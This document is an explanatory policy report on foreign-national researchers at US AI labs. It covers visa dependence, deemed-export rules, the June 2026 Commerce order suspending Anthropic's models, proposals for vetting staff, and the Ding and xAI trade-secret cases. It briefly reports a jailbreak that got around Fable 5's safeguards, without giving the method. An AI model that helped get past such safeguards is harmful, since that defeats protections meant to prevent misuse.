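# Foreign-national researchers in AI labs: vetting, home-government pressure and protection for those who report safety concerns

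## Who are the foreign-national researchers in AI labs, and what ties their jobs to their right to stay?

Many of the people who build advanced AI models in the United States come from other countries. Some work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of these employees may stay in the United States only while an employer sponsors them, so losing their job could force them to leave. US officials worry that a foreign government could recruit or coerce someone with access to a lab's code or models. The employees may therefore face screening at work, as well as pressure from the country they left.

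These researchers also see things that outsiders do not. Labs test their own models for dangerous capabilities, and the public may learn of a misreported test only if someone on the staff speaks up. Whistleblower laws protect some of the people who do. It is harder to say how well those laws work for employees whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer. The answer depends first on who these employees are and what happens to them if they are dismissed.

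### How large the group is

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. This commonly cited figure includes people who have since become US citizens, and it can include Americans who studied abroad. The share who need a visa is therefore lower, by an unknown amount.

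Figures on Chinese researchers mostly come from the Global AI Talent Tracker of MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute. Its staff took a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and noted where each had taken a first degree. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote that study, returned to the data in Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*. Of the sampled researchers then working at US institutions, 31 percent had a first degree from the United States, 27 percent from China, and 11 percent each from India and Europe. When the institute repeated the exercise with NeurIPS 2022, researchers with Chinese first degrees made up nearly half of the whole sample, wherever they worked. (Just Security attributes a rather different set of numbers to the same tracker. Sheehan's are the safer ones to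 use.)

The 2019 sample included 100 researchers at US institutions who had earned their first degrees in China. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, including 41 at companies. People who stay that long often become permanent residents or citizens. A first degree is only a rough proxy for origin and does not show immigration status.

The best estimate of visa numbers comes from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank. Its *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that about a thousand people received an H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, and went into AI jobs in fiscal year 2024. It also puts H-1B holders at 4.3 percent of the US AI workforce. I would treat that percentage with caution, because EIG assumed that every holder stays six years and published counts of US AI jobs range from about 50,000 to 200,000 or more. The 4.3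 percent figure covers AI jobs of every kind, whereas CSET looked at leading researchers, so the two percentages do not contradict each other.

None of this gives the make-up of a particular lab, and Just Security notes that company-level figures are mostly not public. But US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides visa petitions, publishes H-1B data by employer. By Newsweek's count, repeated in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*, USCIS approved 219 H-1B beneficiaries for Anthropic from fiscal year 2021 to 2026. The count covers six years of approvals, so some of those people may have left, and it omits everyone on other visas. A company-wide total for Google would be even less useful, because Google sponsors many H-1B workers for jobs unrelated to DeepMind.

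### Nationality, immigration status and ethnicity

Discussions of "foreign researchers" often run these three together, though each exposes a person to a different pressure.

Nationality here means citizenship. It matters under US export law. If a lab in California shows a foreign person controlled technology, the law treats this as if the lab had sent the technology to that person's country (a deemed export). The term "foreign person" excludes permanent residents and protected refugees and asylees. Citizenship also matters because the home government issues the passport and can stop the holder from leaving again after a visit home.

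Immigration status determines who must leave the country when a job ends. It also gives the US government a way to put pressure on employees. In the registration statement for its planned share listing, Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI regulation could bring "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and Hindustan Times points out that the filing is not evidence of any action against Anthropic's staff.

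Researchers can attract suspicion because of their ethnicity, even though visa and export rules don't depend on it. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, in which 42 percent reported feeling racially profiled by the US government. The survey covered academics and is five years old, so it isn't a reliable estimate for AI lab employees today.

The three do not always go together. A British citizen on an H-1B counts as a foreign person under export law and must leave if the job ends, but has little reason to fear for family in Britain. A Chinese citizen with a green card can lose the job and stay, and is not a foreign person under export law, but still travels on a Chinese passport. An American born in Hangzhou has no visa to lose, but colleagues may still regard her with suspicion, and the Chinese authorities can still put pressure on her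 relatives.

### The H-1B, the O-1 and the green card

The H-1B is for jobs that require specialised theoretical or technical knowledge. The employer files the petition, and the worker's status depends on that job with that employer. Congress allows 65,000 new H-1Bs a year and another 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees, though universities are exempt from the cap. Demand is far higher, so there is an annual lottery. *Trump's immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership* (Wang and Turner Lee, 2025) puts the odds of selection at about one in four, with some estimates nearer one in seven. The government has since replaced the random draw with one weighted by wage level, which should help well-paid engineers. The visa normally lasts three years and can be extended to six.

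The O-1 is for people with "extraordinary ability" in science, the arts, sport and some other fields. A US employer or agent also files this petition. The O-1 has no annual cap and so no lottery, which makes it attractive to researchers with strong publication records, but it gives them no more security than the H-1B if they are dismissed.

A green card, or permanent residence, ends a researcher's dependence on an employer. In the usual employment route, the employer first shows the Department of Labor that it could not find a qualified US worker, then files an immigrant petition with USCIS. The worker must then wait until a green card is available before filing the final application. Researchers of high enough standing can petition for themselves. Congress limits how many green cards may go to people born in any one country, and India and China have the longest queues. Wang and Turner Lee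 write that 400,000 Indian applicants are unlikely to get green cards within their lifetimes.

A worker with a pending green card case has more to lose by leaving the sponsor. If the job ends before USCIS approves the immigrant petition, the worker usually has to start again with a new employer. After approval, the worker generally keeps their place in the queue, but the next employer must still repeat the labour test and the petition. The pending case also allows H-1B extensions beyond the sixth year, so someone in year eight who loses the sponsor needs a new one willing to take on both the visa and the green card.

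A worker who has filed the final green-card application can generally stay in the country while USCIS decides. Once the application has been pending for 180 days, the worker can usually move to a similar job without starting over. But the ability to stay has become less certain. Pabian Law (2026), an immigration firm, warned employers in October that a pending application may not protect a person from immigration enforcement.

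### What happens on dismissal

A federal regulation, 8 CFR 214.1(l)(2), reproduced on the law firm site MyAttorneyUSA, gives workers on H-1B, O-1 and several other visas a grace period when they resign or are dismissed. For up to 60 consecutive days, or until their authorised stay expires if that is sooner, the end of the job does not by itself put them out of status. The grace period also covers their dependants, but it does not allow work and is available only once per authorised stay.

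During those days another employer can file a new petition, and an H-1B worker can usually start the new job once it is filed, before it is approved. Otherwise the worker can apply for a different status or prepare to leave. The former employer must notify the government that an H-1B or O-1 job has ended, so the worker cannot count on the change going unnoticed.

The 60 days are a maximum, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes USCIS, may shorten or refuse them in any individual case. According to *United States* (2026), an alert from the immigration law firm Fragomen, DHS rarely did so until recent months, but refusals are becoming more common.

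DHS now wants to abolish the 60-day grace period. Under a rule proposed on 11 September 2026, workers would lose their status the day after their job ends and would have to leave at once unless they had other permission to stay. DHS argues that this "restores a direct relationship" between a person's status and their job and would save administrative work, according to the abstract reprinted in NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026). Comments closed on 10 November. DHS had not issued a final rule when El Cronista's *Foreign workers who lose their jobs in the U.S.* appeared later that month, so the 60-day period still applies.

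The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members employ many of these workers, opposes ending the grace period. DHS cites more than 1.9 million filings since fiscal year 2018 that may have needed a grace-period check. Shen (2026), in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, replies for the Chamber that DHS never shows how many of them took more than a first look. He adds that ending the grace period would create more work, because dismissed workers would rush to apply for visitor status and their next employers would then have to file a second, dependent petition. This seems right to me about the paperwork, but it does not address DHS's argument of principle that a visa granted for a job should end with the job.

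It is unclear how many dismissed workers find a new sponsor in time. DHS counted 328,758 workers who lost or changed jobs between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, and new employers filed petitions for 5.77 percent of them, according to ETV Bharat's *US Proposes New Rule To Scrap 60-Day Grace Period For H-1B Workers* (2026). That percentage looks too low to be a rehiring rate, because an H-1B worker needs a new petition to change employers.

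### The $100,000 payment

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on certain new H-1B petitions. The payment applies to workers who would get their visa at a consulate abroad and exempts people who move from a student visa to an H-1B inside the United States. Trump has extended it to 21 September 2027.

The government cannot currently collect the $100,000 H-1B fee. A federal court in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025, but a court in Massachusetts struck it down on 8 June 2026 as a tax that the president had no power to impose. The First Circuit appeals court refused to suspend that ruling on 24 July, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026). A California judge also blocked enforcement on 30 September, and the government appealed on 9 October. A hearing on its request to pause the California case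 is set for 14 January 2027, according to National Herald's *H-1B $100,000 fee case*. By October, USCIS had begun approving petitions filed without the fee, Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* reports. The agency has said it will resume collecting the fee if it wins on appeal.

For an engineer already at a lab, the payment matters mainly when combined with the 60-day grace period. A rival lab that hires her within that period owes nothing extra, because it is petitioning for someone already in the country. If she has had to leave first, the rival may be petitioning for someone abroad and could owe $100,000 if the government wins. Abolishing the grace period would put more people in that position.

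DHS proposed a separate $103,265 fee in August 2026. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* explains that it would also reach first-time applicants inside the United States, such as graduating students. The fee would apply to visas under the annual cap, so it would not normally apply when an H-1B worker whom USCIS has already counted against the cap changes jobs.

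### Whistleblowing terms and an invented example

A whistleblower is someone, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger to a person or body able to act on it. A protected disclosure is a report that meets a particular whistleblower law's conditions on what is reported, to whom and how, so that punishing the reporter for it is unlawful. Retaliation is harm, such as dismissal, demotion or threats, done to a person because of a protected disclosure. Even an honest and accurate report can fall outside the law, for example because it goes to the wrong recipient or concerns a danger that no statute covers.

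An invented case shows how these rules can combine to affect one person. An engineer at a frontier lab in California is a Chinese citizen on an H-1B. USCIS has approved the lab's immigrant petition for her, but she is in the queue for people born in China and cannot yet file the final application. Her parents live in China. The lab has tested a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with building a weapon, and has reported the results to the US government. From what she has seen of the test, she believes the report made the model look safer than it is. She could be mistaken, and she has told nobody. If the lab dismissed her, she would have at most 60 days to find another sponsor, and that sponsor would have to repeat the labour test and the petition before she could get her green card.

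## How are foreign-national staff vetted, and when are they shut out of the models?

The engineer in that example can doubt the report only because her lab let her see the test. Export law limits what the lab may show her, and the lab may add its own limits after checking her background. On one evening in June 2026, the US government went further and barred every foreign person at one lab from that lab's two newest models.

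### When showing someone a file counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and know-how that could also have military uses. The deemed-export rule, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, covers the release of "technology" and source code.

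"Technology" here means information required to develop, produce or use an item that the regulations cover. The design of a chip-making machine can qualify. Source code is the version of a program that engineers write and read. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the version that a computer runs.

A release has to reveal the technology to the person. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one. So a lab does not export a design merely by giving a Chinese engineer an account on the network where it is stored, but it may do so once she opens and reads the file.

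Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For a Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada, that country is Canada. Whether the lab needs a licence depends on the country and the technology. Just Security notes that exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive some controlled technology without a licence, but that no comparable exception covers nationals of China. A British researcher may therefore be free to read a document that is off limits to a Chinese colleague.

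If the lab needs a licence, it must apply for each employee separately and include the employee's résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might be diverted. The lab must keep the employee away from the controlled work until it gets an answer. Officials can attach conditions to the licence, such as requiring the safeguards in the lab's technology control plan, its written rules on who may access controlled technology.

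### Why a model's answers and weights matter

Aerospace firms and chip makers have dealt with deemed exports for decades, but they mostly have to guard documents that already exist, whereas a language model can write new ones on request. A tester might ask an unreleased model for help with a weapon to find out how dangerous the model is. If the answer contains information required to develop a controlled item, the lab may have released controlled technology to the tester, even though the model itself was not controlled. According to Just Security, this risk is highest for staff who use internal models, because these are usually more capable and less restricted than the public versions.

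Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also reads the EAR's definition of technology as arguably covering some model outputs. On this reading, each output has to be judged separately. An output the model has not yet produced is only potential access, so this reading gives little support for banning all use of the model.

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, fit the law more easily. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, and both Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review treat direct access to the weights as a likely release of technology. But BIS does not currently enforce a list entry for them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created one, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

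The State Department regulates weapons under a separate, stricter set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a lab can apply for a licence for a Chinese national and may get it, but the State Department's policy under ITAR is to deny such licences, even if the person has a spotless record.

A lab can't always tell in advance which set of rules a model's answer will fall under. Just Security concludes that labs may have to keep some employees out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, including certain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations. These employees could still use the model for other work, but the restriction would exclude the engineer from the kind of test that worries her.

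### The order of 12 June 2026

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and gave a smaller group Mythos 5, which lacks some of them. Soon after the release, a researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

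Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. BIS uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export, and had often used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to named buyers in China. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person", and it expressly covered deemed exports. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane.

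Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and called the order a last resort. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Neither side has published enough evidence for an outsider to settle the dispute.

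Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users, so it switched both models off for every customer. Its own foreign-person staff also lost access. The company referred to "foreign national" employees, a term that ordinarily includes green card holders. Lutnick used the term "foreign person", which excludes them. The order could therefore have barred one Chinese citizen but not another on the same team, if only one of them had a green card.

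Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the worldwide shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Even if Anthropic had no other way to comply that evening, a lab could prepare for another such letter with a technology control plan, which requires it to know which employees are foreign persons and what each of them can access. The lab could then obey a similar order by shutting out only its foreign-person staff while their American colleagues kept working, with much less disruption to itself. The plan normally helps foreign researchers keep their jobs, but it would also make them easier to exclude in an emergency.

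### Was access to the models an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, in the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when an export risks reaching a military intelligence service in certain countries. Lawyers question the reach of this "is informed" letter, which Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls unprecedented, but few dispute that BIS may send such letters.

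The main objection is that a person who queries a hosted model receives only an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The House passed the bill in January, which suggests that its members did not think BIS already had that power.

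Commerce could answer that access to a model can amount to taking it. A rival can ask a model enough questions to train its own system on the answers, a method called distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of using. Harvard Law Review argues that the comparison with object code does not help Commerce. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with effort, yet the EAR does not treat giving someone object code as a deemed export.

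The order covered Canadians and Britons, even though the military-intelligence provision behind it concerns particular countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) reproduces a letter from four House members, from both parties. They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology, and whether unrestricted models had the same capabilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review was required. He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

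These objections help customers more than they help the lab's own researchers. An employee who only queries a model through an internal chat window is in much the same legal position as a customer, but one who works directly with the weights has the technology itself. BIS could answer its critics with a narrower order that covered only weights, which would leave ordinary users alone and fall mostly on foreign-person staff. Rozenshtein warns that it could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

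No court has decided any of this. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with developers in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order vacated, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

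### How the order ended, and how researchers reacted

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed roughly 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories to use Mythos 5. The letter also exempted their foreign-national employees, and Anthropic's own, from the licence requirement for that model. Anthropic's foreign researchers had by then been under the ban for two weeks. The order continued to cover Fable 5 until Lutnick withdrew it entirely on 30 June.

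In the first letter he reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the second letter carried a similar warning, tied to whether Anthropic kept its commitments. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share new models with the government, although sharing is formally voluntary under the president's June executive order. A lab's foreign staff could therefore lose access to its models because of a dispute over a release in which they had no part.

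The concern spread beyond Anthropic. According to Just Security, The Information reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models altogether, and that the idea stayed out of the executive order only because the industry resisted. A post by the account @yonashav, copied on the site Backlist, told OpenAI researchers on visas to plan for probably losing access to internal models, and with it "their ability to do their jobs", within a couple of months. The copy is undated and doesn't give the writer's immigration status. It is one person's forecast and poor evidence of how visa holders in general reacted. Losing access to a model does not end an H-1B visa, but a researcher who can't use the lab's models may soon lose the job the visa depends on.

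### Matching the check to the access

The alternative to a blanket ban is to vet staff according to the damage they could do and to log their exchanges with internal models. Just Security proposes three levels of such vetting. BIS's guidance on technology control plans already lists personnel screening as one element, alongside management commitment, physical and information security, training and self-evaluation. Labs have published little about how they vet staff now.

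Most employees would face only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists of restricted people and organisations. This would include people who write billing software or train small models with no sensitive capabilities.

Just Security offers the "substantive contacts" test in section 126.18 of ITAR as a model for labs, because it focuses on what a person does. Employees who query unreleased models, or who run weapons or cyber evaluations, would undergo a review of their contacts with certain countries. The test covers regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, lasting business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion. Under the same section, nationality alone does not bar a person from access.

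Just Security proposes the closest scrutiny for the few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. It would adapt SEAD-4, the guidelines US agencies use to decide who may hold a security clearance. A reviewer would consider factors such as foreign influence, preference for another country and financial vulnerability. The employee would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the checks would continue for as long as the access lasts.

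The engineer belongs at the middle level because she works with an unreleased model and a dangerous-capability test. She would move to the top level if she could also copy the weights. Her parents complicate her review at the middle level, because a reviewer who takes the wording literally would count a weekly call to them, or dinner with them on a visit home, as continuing contact with nationals of China. A sensible reviewer would ask what her parents do, whether any official has approached them and whether she reported it. A hurried reviewer might just count the contacts, in which case a test meant to assess more than nationality would catch nearly every Chinese citizen with a family.

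Foreign-person status is also a poor guide to risk because people who don't have it may pose one. In October 2026 prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding an audio recorder in a company conference room, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. He is a Saudi citizen and a permanent resident, so the deemed-export rule would not have restricted him. The charge is unproven, but a lab that reserved close vetting for foreign persons would not have closely vetted anyone in his position. It would do better to apply the top level of vetting to everyone who can move the weights, including Americans.

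Amy Kremer of Humans First, an advocacy group that wants closer scrutiny of foreign nationals at AI companies, has a different objection to the focus on weights. She argues that a spy need not steal a model, because knowing what a lab is working on and who its partners are is valuable enough. That is true, but almost everyone at a lab knows some of this. A lab that wanted to protect such information by vetting would have to put its whole staff through the stricter checks or stop hiring from abroad. Just Security argues against ending foreign hiring, saying that researchers turned away from American labs would go to competitors and that China is recruiting them through state programmes such as Qiming.

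### SL5 and the government's offer of help

Some security specialists want labs to go further. RAND, a US research organisation, defines five levels of protection for model weights, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard for that level also proposes graduated vetting, monitoring and limits on access.

Labs are well short of that level. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* relays a Financial Times report that security reviews put both companies at or below level three. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied their security, said that stronger protection would mean cutting some systems off from outside networks and letting fewer employees reach them, which she accepted could slow the work. This need not reduce the number of foreign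 nationals with access, but a manager who has to shorten the list may find it simplest to drop the people whose paperwork takes longest.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting from American intelligence agencies. Even with these hires, a company can't search classified records for an applicant's name.

The government has offered to help labs vet their staff. A week before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), directing the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure their most advanced models. The memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the forms of help. In the arrangement Just Security envisions, agencies would keep the sensitive information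 and send the lab only a recommendation about a person's access.

A recommendation based on intelligence records could clear someone whose family ties look alarming on paper. It would also give the government hidden influence over who works on a private company's models. A lab might hesitate because NSPM-11 itself orders agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. Many readers took this to be aimed at Anthropic. A lab in that position would be asking a government it was openly in dispute with for advice on its staff.

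### What employment law allows

Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) governs background reports that employers get from outside firms. The employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report.

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He said an employer should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. A spy who read the assessment would learn which contacts the investigators had found and which they had missed.

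Just Security replies that labs can protect such information without abolishing the California law. If the government made the assessment under NSPM-11, the secret part would never enter a report that the lab had to hand over. Congress could also override ICRAA's procedures for a defined set of sensitive jobs and leave them in force for everyone else. Either course would meet Lyons's objection, but it would also harm people who are not spies. An investigator may confuse two researchers with the same common Chinese name, and a researcher who has never seen the report cannot point out the mistake. A lab could reduce that harm by giving the employee the factual claims, such as travel dates or employers' names, while withholding how they were obtained.

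Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and it protects visa holders as well as citizens. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973) that it does not forbid distinctions based on citizenship alone, unless they have the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. So a lab may keep a Chinese citizen from controlled technology while it waits for a licence. Excluding an American citizen born in Hangzhou would be much harder to justify, because export law gives the lab no reason to do so. Title VII also makes an exception for jobs with security requirements under a federal statute or executive order, but a vetting scheme that a lab adopted voluntarily would not clearly qualify.

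A separate statute, 8 U.S.C. 1324b, forbids discrimination by citizenship status in hiring, recruitment and dismissal, but this protection covers only US citizens and nationals, refugees, asylees and most permanent residents. It leaves out people on H-1B, O-1 and other temporary visas, as well as permanent residents who wait too long to apply for citizenship. A lab can therefore refuse to hire anyone on an H-1B without violating this provision, but it may well violate it by turning away a recent green card holder in the mistaken belief that export law requires it to.

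In August 2026 OpenAI and Statsig settled Justice Department allegations under this statute that they had made it harder for US workers to apply for jobs connected with green card sponsorship by accepting only paper applications sent by post. According to Mondaq, the terms were a $1.2 million penalty, a fund of up to $2 million for back pay, and three years of monitoring. The case did not involve security vetting, but it gives a lab's lawyers a concrete reason to worry about favouring visa holders. The statute gives them no matching reason to worry about excluding visa holders.

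### What a refused employee can do

An employee denied access to a lab's models has few ways to contest the decision, and most depend on who made it. If an outside firm prepared a report, ICRAA lets the employee ask for a copy. If the lab acted because of her national origin, she can complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, and may later sue. She would have to prove that her origin was the reason, which is difficult when the lab can cite her citizenship and an export rule. A visa holder cannot claim citizenship-status discrimination under section 1324b.

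A refused export licence leaves a foreign-national researcher dependent on the lab, which makes the application and may prefer to give the work to someone who needs no licence. An "is informed" letter goes to the company without warning, so affected employees may first hear of it when their access stops.

Adopting SEAD-4 would not fill the gap. Under a 1995 executive order, people denied a government security clearance are generally entitled to written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal. Those rights are part of the government's clearance system, so a private employer that adopts the guidelines does not have to offer an appeal. Just Security's proposal does not include one either. Unless her contract or the lab's policy provides for a review, the engineer could lose access to the model without learning why.

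## What has screening for foreign spies found, and what has it cost?

Labs vet their staff because one person with the right access could give a foreign government years of work. The trial of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the fullest public record of someone taking AI secrets for a venture in China. A jury convicted him of theft and economic espionage, but the judge later found that prosecutors had not proved he acted to benefit the Chinese government.

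### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Ding, a Chinese citizen, moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019. He became a permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The deemed-export rule does not cover permanent residents, so it would not have restricted him during the thefts, which began in 2022.

He copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

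The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that over the same period he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, around June 2022, and was founding his own, Zhisuan, by early 2023. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late in 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. That December he downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned from Google less than two weeks later. Prosecutors said he had an intern scan his Google badge while he was in China so that he would appear to be at the office.

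In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The theft counts required no link to a foreign state. For economic espionage, prosecutors also had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that they did not have to prove that a government sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported.

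The espionage counts failed largely because the evidence of Ding's intent dated from after the alleged thefts. Prosecutors had charged him with thefts between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came mainly from the following autumn. They argued that he had planned to do so from the start and that the December download continued the same crime. Chhabria replied that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

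Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage on 20 August. He wrote that there was no indication Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and that by late 2023 Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). In June, Chhabria had upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026).

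The record supports theft for private gain, though a better-framed indictment might have come closer to proving more. The difference matters much more to Ding than to Google. If Zhisuan had built its supercomputer and sold time on it to the Chinese government, the government would have benefited regardless of what Ding intended when he copied the files.

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, and the defence asked for home confinement (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day, with two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding's lawyers said he could also be deported. By comparison, Anthony Levandowski received 18 months in 2020 for taking a trade secret from Google's self-driving car project, in a case that involved no foreign government. President Trump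 pardoned him the following January.

The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, and Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, as well as the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and promised unspecified countermeasures.

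Google itself detected the copying and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. But Ding had uploaded files for about a year, and he kept his job for months after he stopped. An alarm on large uploads to private accounts would have been more useful against him than any check based on foreign-person status.

### Xuechen Li and xAI

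The other AI-lab case with a substantial court record is civil. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a Chinese citizen with a Stanford doctorate who had been one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok model. According to the complaint, as summarised in the San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025), Li copied confidential files to a personal system on the day he received the last of roughly $7 million from selling xAI shares, and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. xAI says he deleted logs and renamed files to hide the copying, then admitted it in a handwritten document.

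These remain allegations. A judge issued a temporary restraining order on 2 September 2025, after Li's lawyer conceded that one would be issued. Such an order limits possible harm while a case proceeds and does not decide whether anyone stole anything. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), the lawyer worried that parts of the order could make Li incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, and that he could need access to seized electronics to comply with other parts.

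The order barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files. OpenAI withdrew the offer before he started, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. xAI also sued OpenAI, citing eight employees who had left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and dismissed it for good in June. She held that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Her rulings concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not clear Li.

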